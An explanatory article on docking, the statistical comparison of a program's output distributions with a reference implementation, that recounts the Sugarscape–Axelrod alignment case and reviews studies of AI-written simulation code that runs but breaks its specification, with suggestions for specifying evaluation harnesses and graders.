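# Checking AI-written evaluation and safety code by docking it against a reference implementation

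## What docking compares and how the first case worked

Docking is a way to test whether two computer programs behave alike. A researcher runs both programs many times under the same settings and compares the results statistically. The method comes from simulation science, where researchers in the 1990s wanted to know whether two models of the same social process, built by different people, would lead to the same conclusions. It is also called model alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human intentions.

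AI systems now write a large share of new software, including some that tests other AI systems. An *evaluation harness* gives tasks to an AI model, collects its responses and computes scores. Within an evaluation, the *grader* decides whether a response is correct or acceptable. A *safety monitor* flags harmful or suspicious behaviour by a model. Errors in any of these tools can be hard to notice, since a harness with a scoring bug still prints a score. Docking, which compares a tool's results with those of a separately built version, might catch such errors. However, most of what researchers know about docking comes from simulations, so its use on evaluation and safety tools is largely an inference from that experience.

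### Specifications, runs and distributions

A *specification* is a written description of what a program must do, and an *implementation* is a working program built to meet it. One specification can have many implementations, in different programming languages and by different authors. The AI-written program being checked is the *candidate*, and it is compared with a *reference implementation*, which its users should be able to give reasons for trusting. The candidate is *faithful* if it does what its specification describes, and running without an error message is not enough to show this.

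Many of these programs involve chance. A simulation makes random choices at every step, and a harness may put its questions to a model that samples its answers, so the score varies slightly between runs. Computers produce random-looking numbers from a starting value called the *random seed*. Rerunning a program with the same seed will usually repeat the run, and changing the seed gives a new one. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a program. Fachada, Lopes and colleagues (2015) write in *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* that agent-based models, which simulate many individual actors following simple rules, need many runs with distinct seeds before anyone can test a hypothesis about them. Docking compares *output distributions*, which record the values that come out over all those runs and how often each occurs.

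Interpreting a match requires distinguishing verification from validation. Wilensky and Rand (2007) illustrate the difference in *Making Models Match* with a model of a flock of birds. A modeller writes down that each bird aligns its flight with the birds around it and moves closer to them, but not too close, and then turns this description into code. *Verification* means establishing that the simulated birds behave as described. *Validation* means establishing that the model corresponds to real flocks, for instance by measuring the speeds and turns of living birds. For a grader, verification would show that it applies its written rubric correctly, and validation would show that the rubric rewards the answers it was meant to reward.

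Docking a program against another implementation of the same specification is mainly a form of verification. Wilensky and Rand argue that if two separate implementations produce the same results, that supports the hypothesis that the code matches the description. David, Fachada and Rosa (2017) argue in *Verifying and Validating Simulations* that nobody should call a model verified with reasonable confidence until someone has replicated it or aligned it with a valid existing model. They also warn that an apparent mistake in code is often one of several possible readings of the description, a problem that turns up in nearly every docking exercise.

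Suppose forty runs of the reference average 14 on some measure and forty runs of the candidate average 12. The gap may come from a difference between the programs or from chance differences between the random seeds. Researchers usually use a hypothesis test, which starts from the *null hypothesis* that both sets of runs come from the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as unexpected as the data observed. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance (the significance level, commonly 0.05 or 0.01), the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the programs differ. A p-value above the threshold does not prove that the programs are the same, because there may be too few runs to detect a difference. A test with ten runs can easily miss a gap that one with a thousand would detect.

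### Sugarscape and Axelrod's culture model

The first case compared two models that nobody had designed for comparison. Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan had written a small program about the spread of culture. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell of the Brookings Institution had written Sugarscape, a program of about 20,000 lines that simulates a world whose inhabitants move, eat, trade, fight and reproduce. When Axelrod and his Michigan colleague Michael Cohen read a draft account of Sugarscape, they thought the two models might be "docked", as dissimilar spacecraft dock in orbit. The four worked together on the comparison, and *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) reports the results and includes itemised logs of the hours they spent.

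Axelrod's model is a square grid with an agent on every site. Each agent, which might stand for a village, has a handful of cultural features (such as dress, language and religion), and each feature starts with one of several possible values, chosen at random. At each step the program randomly picks an agent, then one of its neighbours to the north, south, east or west, then one feature. If the two agents have the same value for that feature, the first agent copies the neighbour's value for another feature on which they differ. Otherwise nothing happens. Similar neighbours therefore interact often and grow more alike, while neighbours with nothing in common never interact. The run stops when every pair of neighbours agrees on everything or on nothing. Axelrod then counted the cultural regions (connected blocks of identical agents). His most surprising finding was that the number of surviving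 regions first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger.

To reproduce this, Axtell and Epstein had to switch off most of Sugarscape. They set movement to zero, cut each agent's vision to the four adjacent sites, and put an agent on every site, whereas the original had scattered them thinly. They changed the landscape, which wraps around at the edges, to a bounded square. They also made the number of features and values adjustable, and replaced their own rule for cultural change, which did not depend on similarity, with Axelrod's.

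They worked from a draft of Axelrod's paper and deliberately did not use his source code. The draft left several points open, and it took a meeting in Ann Arbor to settle them. One of these points turned out to be harmless. The draft made the chance of interaction proportional to the share of features that two neighbours had in common, and Axtell had programmed exactly that. Axelrod's program picked one feature at random and checked whether the neighbours matched on it. This is quicker and gives the same probability, because neighbours who share two features out of five will match on a random one two times in five, so two programs can be equally faithful to a model even if their code differs.

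Another discrepancy was real, but Axtell noticed it only two months after the meeting, while preparing to write up the results. In Axelrod's model the active agent copies from its neighbour, whereas in Sugarscape the active agent changed the neighbour. On a full grid without edges, every site has four neighbours and the same chance of changing under either rule. This was no longer true after the move to a bounded square. If a random agent changes a random neighbour, a corner site comes up for change only two-thirds as often as a site in the middle, because only two agents can pick it and each picks it one time in three. Axtell and colleagues mention no failed test that led him to the discrepancy. He corrected the program before generating the published runs.

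The four researchers knowingly left one more difference in place because they judged it small. Axelrod's program samples agents with replacement. It draws one at random at every step, so the same agent can come up twice in a row or wait a long time for a turn. Sugarscape samples without replacement, shuffling the list of agents, giving each one turn in that order, and then shuffling again.

### The twelve comparisons

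The group decided early on that the distributions of Sugarscape's and Axelrod's results had to be statistically indistinguishable, a stricter standard than having the results fall in the same order. They made twelve comparisons, each of the number of cultural regions left at the end.

Nine of them used a 10 by 10 grid, with 5, 10 or 15 features, 5, 10 or 15 possible values per feature, and ten runs of each program at every setting. These comparisons used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the results and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. Pairing each run of one program with each run of the other gives 100 pairs. For each program, the test counts the pairs in which that program gave the higher number, with a tie counting as half. The test's statistic, U, is the smaller of the two counts. If the programs behave alike, U should be near 50. The null hypothesis is rejected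 at the 5 per cent level when U is 23 or less, and U was above 23 in all nine comparisons.

The other three comparisons kept 5 features and 15 values and varied the size of the grid, with forty runs per program. Here the authors used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test, which they had avoided for the sets of ten because it has low power in small samples, meaning a low probability of detecting a difference of a given size. For each possible number of regions, the test compares the share of each program's runs that ended at or below that number. The K-S statistic is the widest gap between the two shares. With forty runs on each side, a gap above 0.304 rejects the hypothesis of identical distributions at the 5 per cent level. The gap was 0.225 for the 5 by 5 grid and 0.175 for the 10 by 10 grid. For the 20 by 20 grid it was 0.5, with an average of 16.25 regions left in Axelrod's model and only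 9.23 in the modified Sugarscape. Chance differences between seeds are not a plausible explanation, since two sets of forty runs from one distribution would show so wide a gap about once in ten thousand tries.

Eleven comparisons showed no detectable difference and one failed badly, which surprised Axtell and colleagues after their work to align the programs. Axelrod spent five and a half hours on possible causes, including a bug in his own code or in Axtell's, and on tests to separate them. The likely cause was the order of activation. In Axelrod's model, 400 random draws from the 400 agents on a 20 by 20 grid miss about 37 per cent of them, pick another 37 per cent once, and pick the remaining 26 per cent twice or more. In Sugarscape, every agent got exactly one turn over the same number of steps. Axtell and colleagues had described the effect of this difference as slight, saying that most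 agents in Axelrod's model would be active once and a few never or several times. Their explanation for the failed comparison is that the more even influence in Sugarscape let cultures converge further, which fits its lower count of regions.

Axtell changed the activation rule in ten minutes. He then reran the model (forty of the runs took eight hours), and the twelve comparisons no longer produced any rejections.

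| Setting | Axelrod's model | Sugarscape, shuffled turns | Sugarscape, fresh random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10, 5 features, 5 values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 ± 0.4 |
| 10 by 10, 5 features, 10 values | 3.2 ± 1.8 | 5.3 ± 3.9 | 4.1 ± 1.3 |
| 10 by 10, 5 features, 15 values | 20.0 ± 10.1 | 21.3 ± 12.6 | 18.8 ± 9.7 |
| 10 by 10, 10 features, 15 values | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 0.7 | 1.9 ± 1.0 |
| 10 by 10, 15 features, 15 values | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
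| 10 by 10, the other four settings | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 by 20, 5 features, 15 values | 16.25 | 9.23 | 14.8 ± 7.0 |

*Mean number of cultural regions, with standard deviations where Axtell and colleagues give them and they are not zero. Each mean covers ten runs on the 10 by 10 grid and forty on the 20 by 20 grid.*

This diagnosis is convincing because the researchers changed one thing, for a reason they could state beforehand, and the one failure went away. The eleven passes are harder to interpret. In five of the nine small-sample settings, every run of both original programs ended with a single culture, and programs with quite different rules can end there too. When Axtell and Epstein later let the agents roam for sugar, the setting that had produced about 20 regions produced 1.1 on average, and when they paired agents at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended with one culture.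 A badly wrong program might well have passed at those five settings. Elsewhere the tests had little data. Means of 3.2 and 5.3 counted as a match on ten runs each, and the researchers themselves were uneasy that doing fewer runs makes it easier to pass.

The project took about 60 hours, 23 of Axelrod's and 37 of Axtell's, including the two extra experiments with moving and randomly paired agents but not the writing of the paper. Only about five of Axtell's hours went into the original changes to the code. Running the programs on the Macintosh computers of the time and analysing the output took far longer. Conditions were also favourable. Axelrod's model was simple enough to describe almost completely in prose, he was available to answer questions, and he still had the results of all 210 individual runs, which the statistical tests required.

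### Three levels of equivalence

The authors used these results to define a scale that modellers still use. Its strictest level is *numerical identity*, where both programs give exactly the same output. The 1996 case met this standard only in the trivial settings where everything ended in one region. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* that programs with random elements generally cannot meet it unless they share roughly the same code, including the random number generator and the seeds. Even that may not be enough. Wilensky and Rand point to evidence that a program run twice on the same machine with the same parameters does not always repeat its results exactly.

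The authors tested for *distributional equivalence*, which means that the two programs' outputs are statistically indistinguishable over many runs. *Relational equivalence* is weaker and requires only the same pattern among the results, such as the same ranking or trend. The failed comparison on the 20 by 20 grid still met this weaker standard. Sugarscape's average number of regions there was far too low, but it was lower than its average on the 10 by 10 grid, so the number of regions rose and then fell with grid size, as Axelrod had found.

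Whether relational equivalence is enough depends on what people want from the program. Axelrod cared most about the rise and fall, which appeared before anyone changed the activation rule. By analogy, suppose two evaluation harnesses rank five AI models in the same order, but one scores every model ten points lower. The harnesses may be interchangeable for someone choosing the best model, but not for a developer who must hold back any model scoring above a fixed danger threshold.

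In practice, a replication can reach relational equivalence without matching the original quantitatively. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tried to reproduce an influential 2016 model of a stock market split across two exchanges, in which a fast trader profits from other traders' delayed information. They used both the published paper and code that its authors had released with a later study. They reached relational equivalence on most measures, but had to reject a quantitative match in the settings where information arrived with a delay, which the model was built to study. They report that published claims of successfully replicating agent-based market models have rarely gone beyond the relational level.

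### Docking and reimplementation

Axtell and colleagues used "docking" more narrowly than most later authors do. They meant comparing two models that bear on the same phenomenon but have different mechanisms and purposes. They distinguished this from what they called reimplementation, where a programmer sets out to reproduce an earlier model as closely as possible. They knew of a few reimplementations but found them less interesting. They wanted to learn whether one theory contained another as a special case, as Einstein's account of gravity contains Newton's.

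Some later writers keep to the narrow sense. *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* (2021) describes docking as modifying one model until its outputs resemble those of another that embodies a different theory. Wilensky and Rand also separate docking from replication, yet their list of docking exercises includes a classic supply-chain game that two researchers only rebuilt on several platforms. By 2010 the distinction had almost disappeared. In *Divide and Conquer*, Arifin, Davis and colleagues (2010) treat docking, alignment and replication as synonyms, and they docked four programs, two in C++ and two in Java, that all implemented the same description of a malaria mosquito's life cycle.

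The wider sense suits AI-written code, where the candidate and reference are supposed to do the same job, so a mismatch can indicate an error. Neither Axelrod's activation rule nor Sugarscape's was an error, because each program followed its own author's design. If both had been written from one specification that called for a fresh random draw at every step, Sugarscape's shuffled list would have been a bug. If the specification had required only that agents act "in random order", both programs could arguably have met it, and its ambiguous wording would have been at fault. A mismatch can also come from an error in the reference.

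In a recent example of the wider kind, Lara-Lopez, Trejos-Zelaya and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, implemented one specification in six simulation frameworks and ran each version 10,000 times. On three summary measures, five of the versions were statistically indistinguishable and the sixth deviated consistently. The comparison tested fidelity to a specification and used a thousand times as many runs per program as Axtell and Axelrod had for most of their settings. Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, applied the same idea to AI-written code. They gave 17 language models the full specification of a predator-prey simulation and compared the resulting programs with a trusted implementation.

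## How often AI-written code runs but breaks its specification

A program is *executable* if it runs to the end and returns output in the expected form. An executable program can still be unfaithful, and the value of docking AI-written code depends on how often AI systems write such programs.

Until recently there was almost no data on how often AI-written code runs but breaks its specification. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a literature review with data up to March 2025, found 22 studies that had used language models in agent-based modelling. Most put the language model inside the simulation, for instance to make the agents' decisions, and only one was mainly about generating code.

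### A predator-prey model written from its description

The experiment by Fachada and colleagues comes closest to docking AI-written code against a reference. They used PPHPC (Predator-Prey for High-Performance Computing), a simulation published in 2015 so that programmers could compare implementations in different languages. Prey and predators move at random on a grid whose edges wrap around. They lose energy as they move, gain it by eating, may reproduce once they have enough, and die when they have none. Prey eat food that grows back in each cell after a fixed delay, and predators eat prey. In each step, all the animals move, then the food regrows, and then the animals act one at a time in random order, each trying first to eat and then to reproduce. A programmer can easily get such rules slightly wrong, and the Sugarscape case showed how much the order of activation can matter.

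The reference implementation was in NetLogo, a programming language for agent-based models. There are good reasons to trust it: the model's designers documented its statistical behaviour in detail, and validated versions also exist in Java and C. The prompt contained the full specification in the ODD format (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard layout for describing such models. It asked for a single Python function and listed the function's 14 inputs and six outputs, which include the numbers of prey and predators and their average energy. The researchers switched off web search and code execution, so each language model had to write the program in one go without running it. Each language model got six trials.

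Fachada and colleagues first gave each program a trial run of five steps. If the program completed it, they ran it 30 times for 4,000 steps under each of two parameter sets, the second of which produces denser populations. They reduced each run's output to a few numbers (its principal components) and tested whether the candidate's 30 runs and the reference's 30 could have come from the same distribution. They scored each program from 1 to 6 by how far it got, and the top score required a match under both parameter sets.

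| Score | Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No usable code | 3 |
| 2 | Syntax error | 3 |
| 3 | Crash or timeout in the trial run | 25 |
| 4 | Output in the wrong format | 30 |
| 5 | Completed all runs, but results differed from the reference | 15 |
| 6 | Completed all runs, with results statistically indistinguishable from the reference | 20 |

*Counts from the scores that Fachada and colleagues list for 16 models with six trials each. Their list omits Qwen3, the seventeenth model in the study.*

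Of the 35 programs that completed all their runs, 15 (43 per cent) diverged from the reference. A user who accepted every program that ran and returned a well-formed table would have accepted these 15 as well. Every failed comparison had a p-value below 0.001, so none was borderline.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 matched the reference in all six trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four, Grok 3 and Mistral Large in three each, and the two large DeepSeek models in two each. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote four programs that completed every run, but none matched. Excluding GPT-4.1, 15 of the remaining 29 programs diverged. GPT-4.1's perfect record is limited evidence of its reliability, because a model that failed 39 per cent of the time would still succeed six times in a row about once in twenty tries.

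Three programs, one by DeepSeek-R1 and two by Mistral Large, matched under the first parameter set and failed under the second. No program did the reverse. If the researchers had used only the first set, they would have counted 23 faithful programs instead of 20. They suggest that agents interact more in denser populations, which makes small errors more visible. By the same reasoning, a third parameter set might have revealed errors in some of the 20 programs that passed.

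A program that matches the reference may still be hard to use because it is slow. One written by Grok 3 took more than seven and a half hours per run in the denser setting, compared with 20 seconds for the NetLogo version. Thirty runs took about 230 hours of computing time.

The language models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and Fachada and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot from July 2025. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence about current systems. But the task was easy in some ways. PPHPC has been public since 2015, so its description or code may have been in the language models' training data, although the researchers know of no public Python version. They also consider its specification unusually complete, and expect published descriptions of other simulation models to be worse. They tested only one simulation, with one wording of the prompt.

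### Replications with newer systems

Newer AI systems have replicated simulations successfully, though some reports cover only a single case. In *A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models* (2026), Crooks and two colleagues moved an agent-based model called Ya-TASERPS from NetLogo to Mesa, a Python library. One copy of GPT-5.4 studied the source code, planned the work and reviewed the results, while another wrote the new program in stages, each of which a human researcher had to approve. The team then ran both versions on the same 729 combinations of settings, with ten seeds for each. The two versions broadly agreed on which inputs had a significant effect and in which direction, which is relational equivalence. This result is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.4 gets such a program wrong, because people had corrected the work along the way. The AI was also translating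 existing code, which is easier to do faithfully than writing a program from a description.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026), language models turned a diagram of a call centre into a structured specification, and ordinary software converted that into a running simulation. Over 115 runs, the simulation's results did not differ significantly from those of a hand-coded version on any of six measures. This study too covered only one simulation model, and the AI did not write the simulation code.

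Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) report failure rates for recent systems in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 written descriptions of 18 factory-modelling tasks, from a single machine to published production lines. The AI worked as an agent and could run and revise its model before finishing. A separate program then ran the finished model and the researchers' own reference model 100 times each. The AI's model counted as valid if its averages were demonstrably within 5 per cent of the reference's for throughput and for how busy the machines were, and within 15 per cent for queue contents and waiting times.

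Out of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model, six hit a limit on how much text the AI could process, and 30 produced a model that ran normally but gave wrong answers. Those 30 were about 13 per cent of the finished models, and an automatic check that each model could be built and run caught none of them.

The wrong models are a smaller share of everything that ran here than in the predator-prey experiment, but a much larger share of the failures. Fachada and colleagues had 76 unsuccessful programs, of which only 15 ran far enough to produce wrong results. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had 36 unsuccessful attempts, of which 30 looked like successes. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the change makes sense because an agent that can run its own code will usually notice a crash and fix it, whereas it gets no such warning when a number is wrong.

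Half of the 30 silent errors were the same mistake on a single task. The agent stopped two workstations for an operator's break but left the operator assigned to the half-finished part, so the simulator counted the break as work. It reported that the operator was busy 94 per cent of the time instead of the correct 88 per cent. Throughput and queue contents were right, so all 15 models would have passed a comparison of those measures alone.

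Another nine errors came from a confusing statement in one request that demand "has doubled". The starting model already included the doubled demand, and all nine attempts doubled it again. It is debatable whether these programs broke their specification or followed a bad one. The remaining errors included a priority rule that nobody had asked for and two models that treated minutes as hours.

Opus 5.5 also wrote programs for six of the tasks from scratch in Python, and all 18 were valid. When it used the researchers' simulator for the same tasks, 15 of 18 were valid, and all three failures came from the operator mistake. The instructions for the Python version almost ruled that mistake out because they defined each measure exactly, including that "busy" meant working on a part.

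### Code that solves the wrong equations

Failure rates were much higher in a study of physics simulations. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 220 requests for simulations in MOOSE, an open-source platform for problems such as heat flow and mechanical stress. An expert had written a reference solution for each request. The researchers built a verifier that works out which equations a piece of code describes, instead of comparing outputs.

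This is possible because a MOOSE user does not program the calculation step by step. The user writes an input file that lists the parts of an equation, and the platform solves it. Take a substance that spreads through a plate with a hole in it, which follows the equation

∂c/∂t − ∇·(D∇c) = s

Here *c* is the concentration at each point, *D* is how easily the substance spreads there, and *s* is the amount added or removed. The first term is the change in concentration over time, and the second describes the spreading. Each of the three terms corresponds to an object in the input file. The file also sets the starting concentration and what happens at the edges.

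The verifier has a table that gives the mathematical term for each type of object. It goes through the file, looks up every term and its coefficients, and reconstructs the equation with its boundary and starting conditions. It does the same for the expert's file, puts both results into a standard form so that object order and variable names make no difference, and compares them item by item. It marks each item as satisfied or violated, or as unresolved if it cannot reconstruct it. If the AI left out the source *s*, MOOSE would solve the shorter equation without an error message, and the verifier would list a missing term.

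Song and colleagues checked the verifier by altering the expert files. The verifier accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged. Of the 1,313 alterations that changed the physics, it flagged 1,286 as violations, left 27 undecided and accepted none.

In the main comparison of newer models, each AI wrote down the specification it intended to implement before writing the input file. For four of the five models (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two sizes of GPT-5.4), 57 to 68 per cent of the files that ran contained at least one confirmed violation. GPT-6 Sol had the highest rate (97 of 143), while GPT-6.1 Terra's was much lower at 30 per cent (40 of 133). In a separate test where the models did not write down a specification first, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 60 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The most common violations in that test were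 wrong coefficients and wrong boundary conditions.

The test conditions were harsh, since each model had one attempt and could not run its file, and the OpenAI models had step-by-step reasoning switched off. The definition of a file that "ran" was generous, as MOOSE only had to begin solving or report no error within two seconds. Counting only files that ran to completion lowers the rates a little, to between 39 and 56 per cent in the test without a plan. The verifier is strict and flags even an equivalent solution if it uses different units. It also treats the expert's file as correct, though the researchers had to fix errors in 34 of the 220 expert files before their final count.

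A violation in the code may not affect the result, so Song and colleagues also solved a subset of 98 requests and compared the solutions with the expert's. Of 63 outputs with a confirmed violation, 56 differed from the expert's solution by more than 1 per cent, as did six of the 48 outputs that had passed every check. This is also a small test of docking. Comparing outputs alone, with a tolerance of 1 per cent, would have caught 89 per cent of the files with violations, missed seven, and flagged six files in which the verifier found nothing wrong.

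### Wrong inputs, wrong readings and different agent setups

In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write code for OrcaFlex, which simulates mooring lines, pipelines and similar structures at sea. They inspected 100 of its programs by hand. Seventy ran, but 22 of those (31 per cent) failed the task they were written for.

Sixteen of these programs simulated the wrong physical system. In some tasks that involved lowering a load to the seabed, the program used a cable 55 mm thick instead of the specified 70 mm, with little more than half the required stiffness. One program with this mistake overestimated the peak force of a 65-tonne load on the seabed by 37 per cent. The other six simulated the right system but reported the wrong quantity. One gave a force of +607.23 kilonewtons when the correct answer was −607.23. An evaluation harness could fail similarly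 by running a test correctly but computing the score from the wrong field, although Xue and colleagues did not study such tools.

The researchers also tested GPT-6 Sol, which had no special training for OrcaFlex. About 27.5 per cent of its programs ran and 7.8 per cent completed the task, so roughly seven in ten of the programs that ran failed a later check. Some of those checks were for missing or unreadable files rather than wrong physics.

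The rate can vary greatly between agent setups that use the same language model. An agent setup is the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it submit an answer. In *Beyond Executable Models*, Wang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in two setups on tasks in Modelica, a language engineers use to describe physical systems as equations. One setup was Claude Code, a general coding agent. The other was Pufibara, which Wang designed for this kind of work. Pufibara keeps a list of the requirements throughout the task and treats earlier test results as out of date whenever the agent changes the Modelica model. Hidden tests checked whether each submission behaved as the task required.

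On 38 hard tasks that asked for a new model, Claude Code submitted a model that ran but behaved wrongly 21 times, and Pufibara did so four times. The gap in completed tasks was smaller. Of all 50 tasks of this type, including 12 easier ones, Pufibara passed 32 and Claude Code passed 26. Many of the silent failures Pufibara avoided therefore seem to have become visible ones, such as a model that did not run or a missing submission. That still helps the user, who at least knows that the task is unfinished. Wang ran each task only once per setup, and the comparison does not show which feature of Pufibara made the difference.

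### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be tempting to average these results into one failure rate for AI-written code, but they measure different things.

| Study | Authors of the code | What the rate counts | How the researchers judged fidelity | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fachada and colleagues | 16 models from 2024 and 2025, one attempt per trial | 35 programs that completed all runs | Output distributions against a reference | 43% |
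| Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, as agents | 237 finished models | Averages within set margins of a reference | 13% |
| Song and colleagues | Five GPT models, one attempt | 78 to 143 runnable files per model | Equations against an expert's file | 30–68% |
| Xue and colleagues | A small, specially trained model, one attempt | 70 programs that ran | Inspection by hand | 31% |
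| Wang | Claude Sonnet 5 in two agent setups | 38 hard tasks | Hidden tests of behaviour | 55% and 11% |

Differences in how the studies judge fidelity could alone explain large gaps between their error rates. Song and colleagues count a wrong coefficient as a violation even if it barely affects the solution, whereas the factory study would accept any model whose averages stayed within the margins. The choice of tasks also affects the rates. Wang classified tasks as hard partly because agents had done badly on them, so a high failure rate on those tasks is expected. The attempts within a study are also not independent. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira would have had half as many silent errors if they had left out the one task with the operator's break.

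The failure rate for a single set of programs depends on whether one counts programs or answers. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 write 62 simulators of processes such as loan applications and pharmacy orders. They tested each simulator on what would have happened if some detail had been different. Nineteen of the 62 programs (31 per cent) gave at least one wrong answer, but only 4.4 per cent of answers were wrong. None of the errors came from the 16 programs that an ordinary coding agent had written. Most came from a platform that accepts a simulator once it reproduces past records closely enough. A program can pass that test while ignoring inputs that never varied in those records.

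None of these studies tested an evaluation harness, a grader or a safety monitor, so any estimate of their failure rate is a guess. Evaluation code may be easier for an AI to write than a specialised physics simulation, since most of it is ordinary data processing. But a project's notes on how to score answers are probably less complete than the PPHPC specification.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) is somewhat closer to evaluation work because it concerns programs that compute statistics from data. AI agents had to reproduce the results of social-science papers without seeing the original code. Depending on the agent, 75 to 91 per cent of the estimated effects had the same sign as in the paper, but even the strongest models exactly matched only a little over 40 per cent of the estimates and standard errors after rounding. Some of the mismatches may come from choices left unstated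 in the papers, such as which records to drop. An AI that writes a harness from a short description faces similar gaps if nobody has stated how to score a refusal, a timeout or an answer in the wrong format.

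## Writing the specification and keeping the two implementations independent

When a specification leaves something open, the two authors may fill the gap differently, and docking then shows that their programs' outputs differ. But if both authors fill it in the same way, and the specification's writer meant something else, the outputs match and docking finds nothing. When the same input makes several separately written programs fail, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. A more exact specification prevents some of these failures, and choosing authors who are unlikely to make the same mistakes prevents others.

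### What a specification has to settle

The Sugarscape comparison depended on the order agents acted in, how the program drew them at random, and what happened at the edges of the grid. Ties, comparisons and output formats cause similar problems. The examples below are invented, but anyone specifying an evaluation harness would face choices like these.

| Detail | Wording that leaves it open | Wording that settles it |
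|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Remove duplicate questions and draw a sample of 100. | Remove duplicates first, then draw the sample. |
| Ties | Ask each question four times and keep the most common answer. | If two answers are equally common, keep the one that appeared first. |
| Boundaries | Report the average score for each topic. | If a topic has no scored questions, report it as missing, not as zero. |
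| Comparisons | Use 0.8 as the cut-off for flagging a response. | Flag a response if its risk score is 0.8 or higher. |
| Random draws | Test every model on 100 random questions. | Draw 100 different questions once and give the same 100 to every model. |
| Output format | Report the accuracy. | Report accuracy as an unrounded fraction from 0 to 1, counting refusals as wrong. |

The vague versions all read naturally, so a programmer may not notice having made a choice.

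Simulation modellers mostly rely on ODD, the format that Fachada and colleagues used for their predator-prey prompt. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version, which has seven elements. An ODD description begins with the model's purpose and the patterns it should reproduce. It then lists the kinds of entity and their variables, and outlines which entities do what in each time step, in what order, and when their variables change. The fourth element covers design concepts, such as what agents can sense and which parts of the model are random. The last three give the starting state, any input data, and the full details of every process.

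ODD therefore has a place for most of the details in the table, but it is still a format for prose. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues accept that even text with equations and pseudo-code may lack details that a replicator needs. They think one reason is that modellers describe the model they have in mind, which is always simpler than the program. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

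That is good advice for documenting a finished model, but it can cause trouble in docking. If the reference has a bug, an accurate description of its behavior makes the bug part of the specification, and a second program that follows the specification will reproduce it. A specification for checking AI-written code should describe what the program ought to do, and it should exist before the code does. The protocol's advice on linking the description to the code also needs care. The links help a reader who is stuck on an ambiguous sentence, but a second author who follows them is no longer working independently.

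*VISA* (He, 2026) replaces most of the prose with eight tables. Four describe the agents' types, their variables, what each type can observe, and the functions that change the variables. The other four cover outside data, inputs and outputs, the schedule, and the tests that the finished model should pass. For every step in the schedule, the modeller must choose one of four modes. In *synchronous* mode, all agents act on the state of the world at the start of the step. In *sequential* mode, they act one at a time in a fixed order, and in *random-order* mode, the program reshuffles that order at each step. In *asynchronous* mode, they act at independently drawn times or in response to events. Sugarscape's shuffled list is random-order, while Axelrod's fresh draws are closer to asynchronous, so a schedule in this format could have exposed the difference before anyone ran the programs.

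VISA also has 19 consistency rules, which a language model can check with instructions that He supplies. Four apply within a single table and 15 compare entries across tables. For example, every function must appear in the schedule, every scheduled function must exist, every variable that changes during a run must have a function that changes it, and a function may use only information its agent can observe. The rules catch omissions and contradictions that a reader of a long prose description could easily miss.

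According to He, a specification that satisfies every rule is "guaranteed complete, consistent, and reproducible". That claim is too strong, as He's own worked example of competing vendors shows. In the example, a vendor's sales equal its share of total demand plus random noise. This formula will usually give a fraction, but one table defines sales as a whole number, and there is no instruction for rounding. It is also unclear whether all vendors share one random draw per step or each gets its own. None of the 19 rules covers rounding or random draws. The example does cover unchanged sales, because a vendor raises its price if sales rose and otherwise lowers it.

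He also tried the format on three existing models. Python versions of two NetLogo models reproduced their main patterns. In one, wolves evolved shorter strides when long strides used energy and longer strides when they did not, as in the original. This is relational equivalence, since He did not compare the distributions statistically. The third model, an industrial simulation of contacts in an aged-care facility, satisfied all 19 rules, but He could not reproduce it because it depended on a proprietary movement library and unavailable data.

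### When part of the program is a language model

Some graders and safety monitors call a language model, so their behaviour depends on the exact prompt and on how the program reads the reply. Standard ODD has no place to record either. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adds five blocks to the format for simulations whose agents are language models. These cover the agent's memory and possible actions, its persona, the exact model version and settings, each call to the model, and validation.

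The block on calls matters most for docking. For each call, it lists what information goes into the prompt, the exact fixed text, the order of the parts, and what to drop if the prompt gets too long. It also covers how the program extracts an answer from the reply, what makes an answer invalid, how many times to retry, and what to do if every attempt fails. The modeller reports how often that happened. Downes and colleagues did not study graders, but most of these items would apply to graders too. Two graders with the same rubric could give different scores if one treats an unreadable verdict as a fail and the other asks again.

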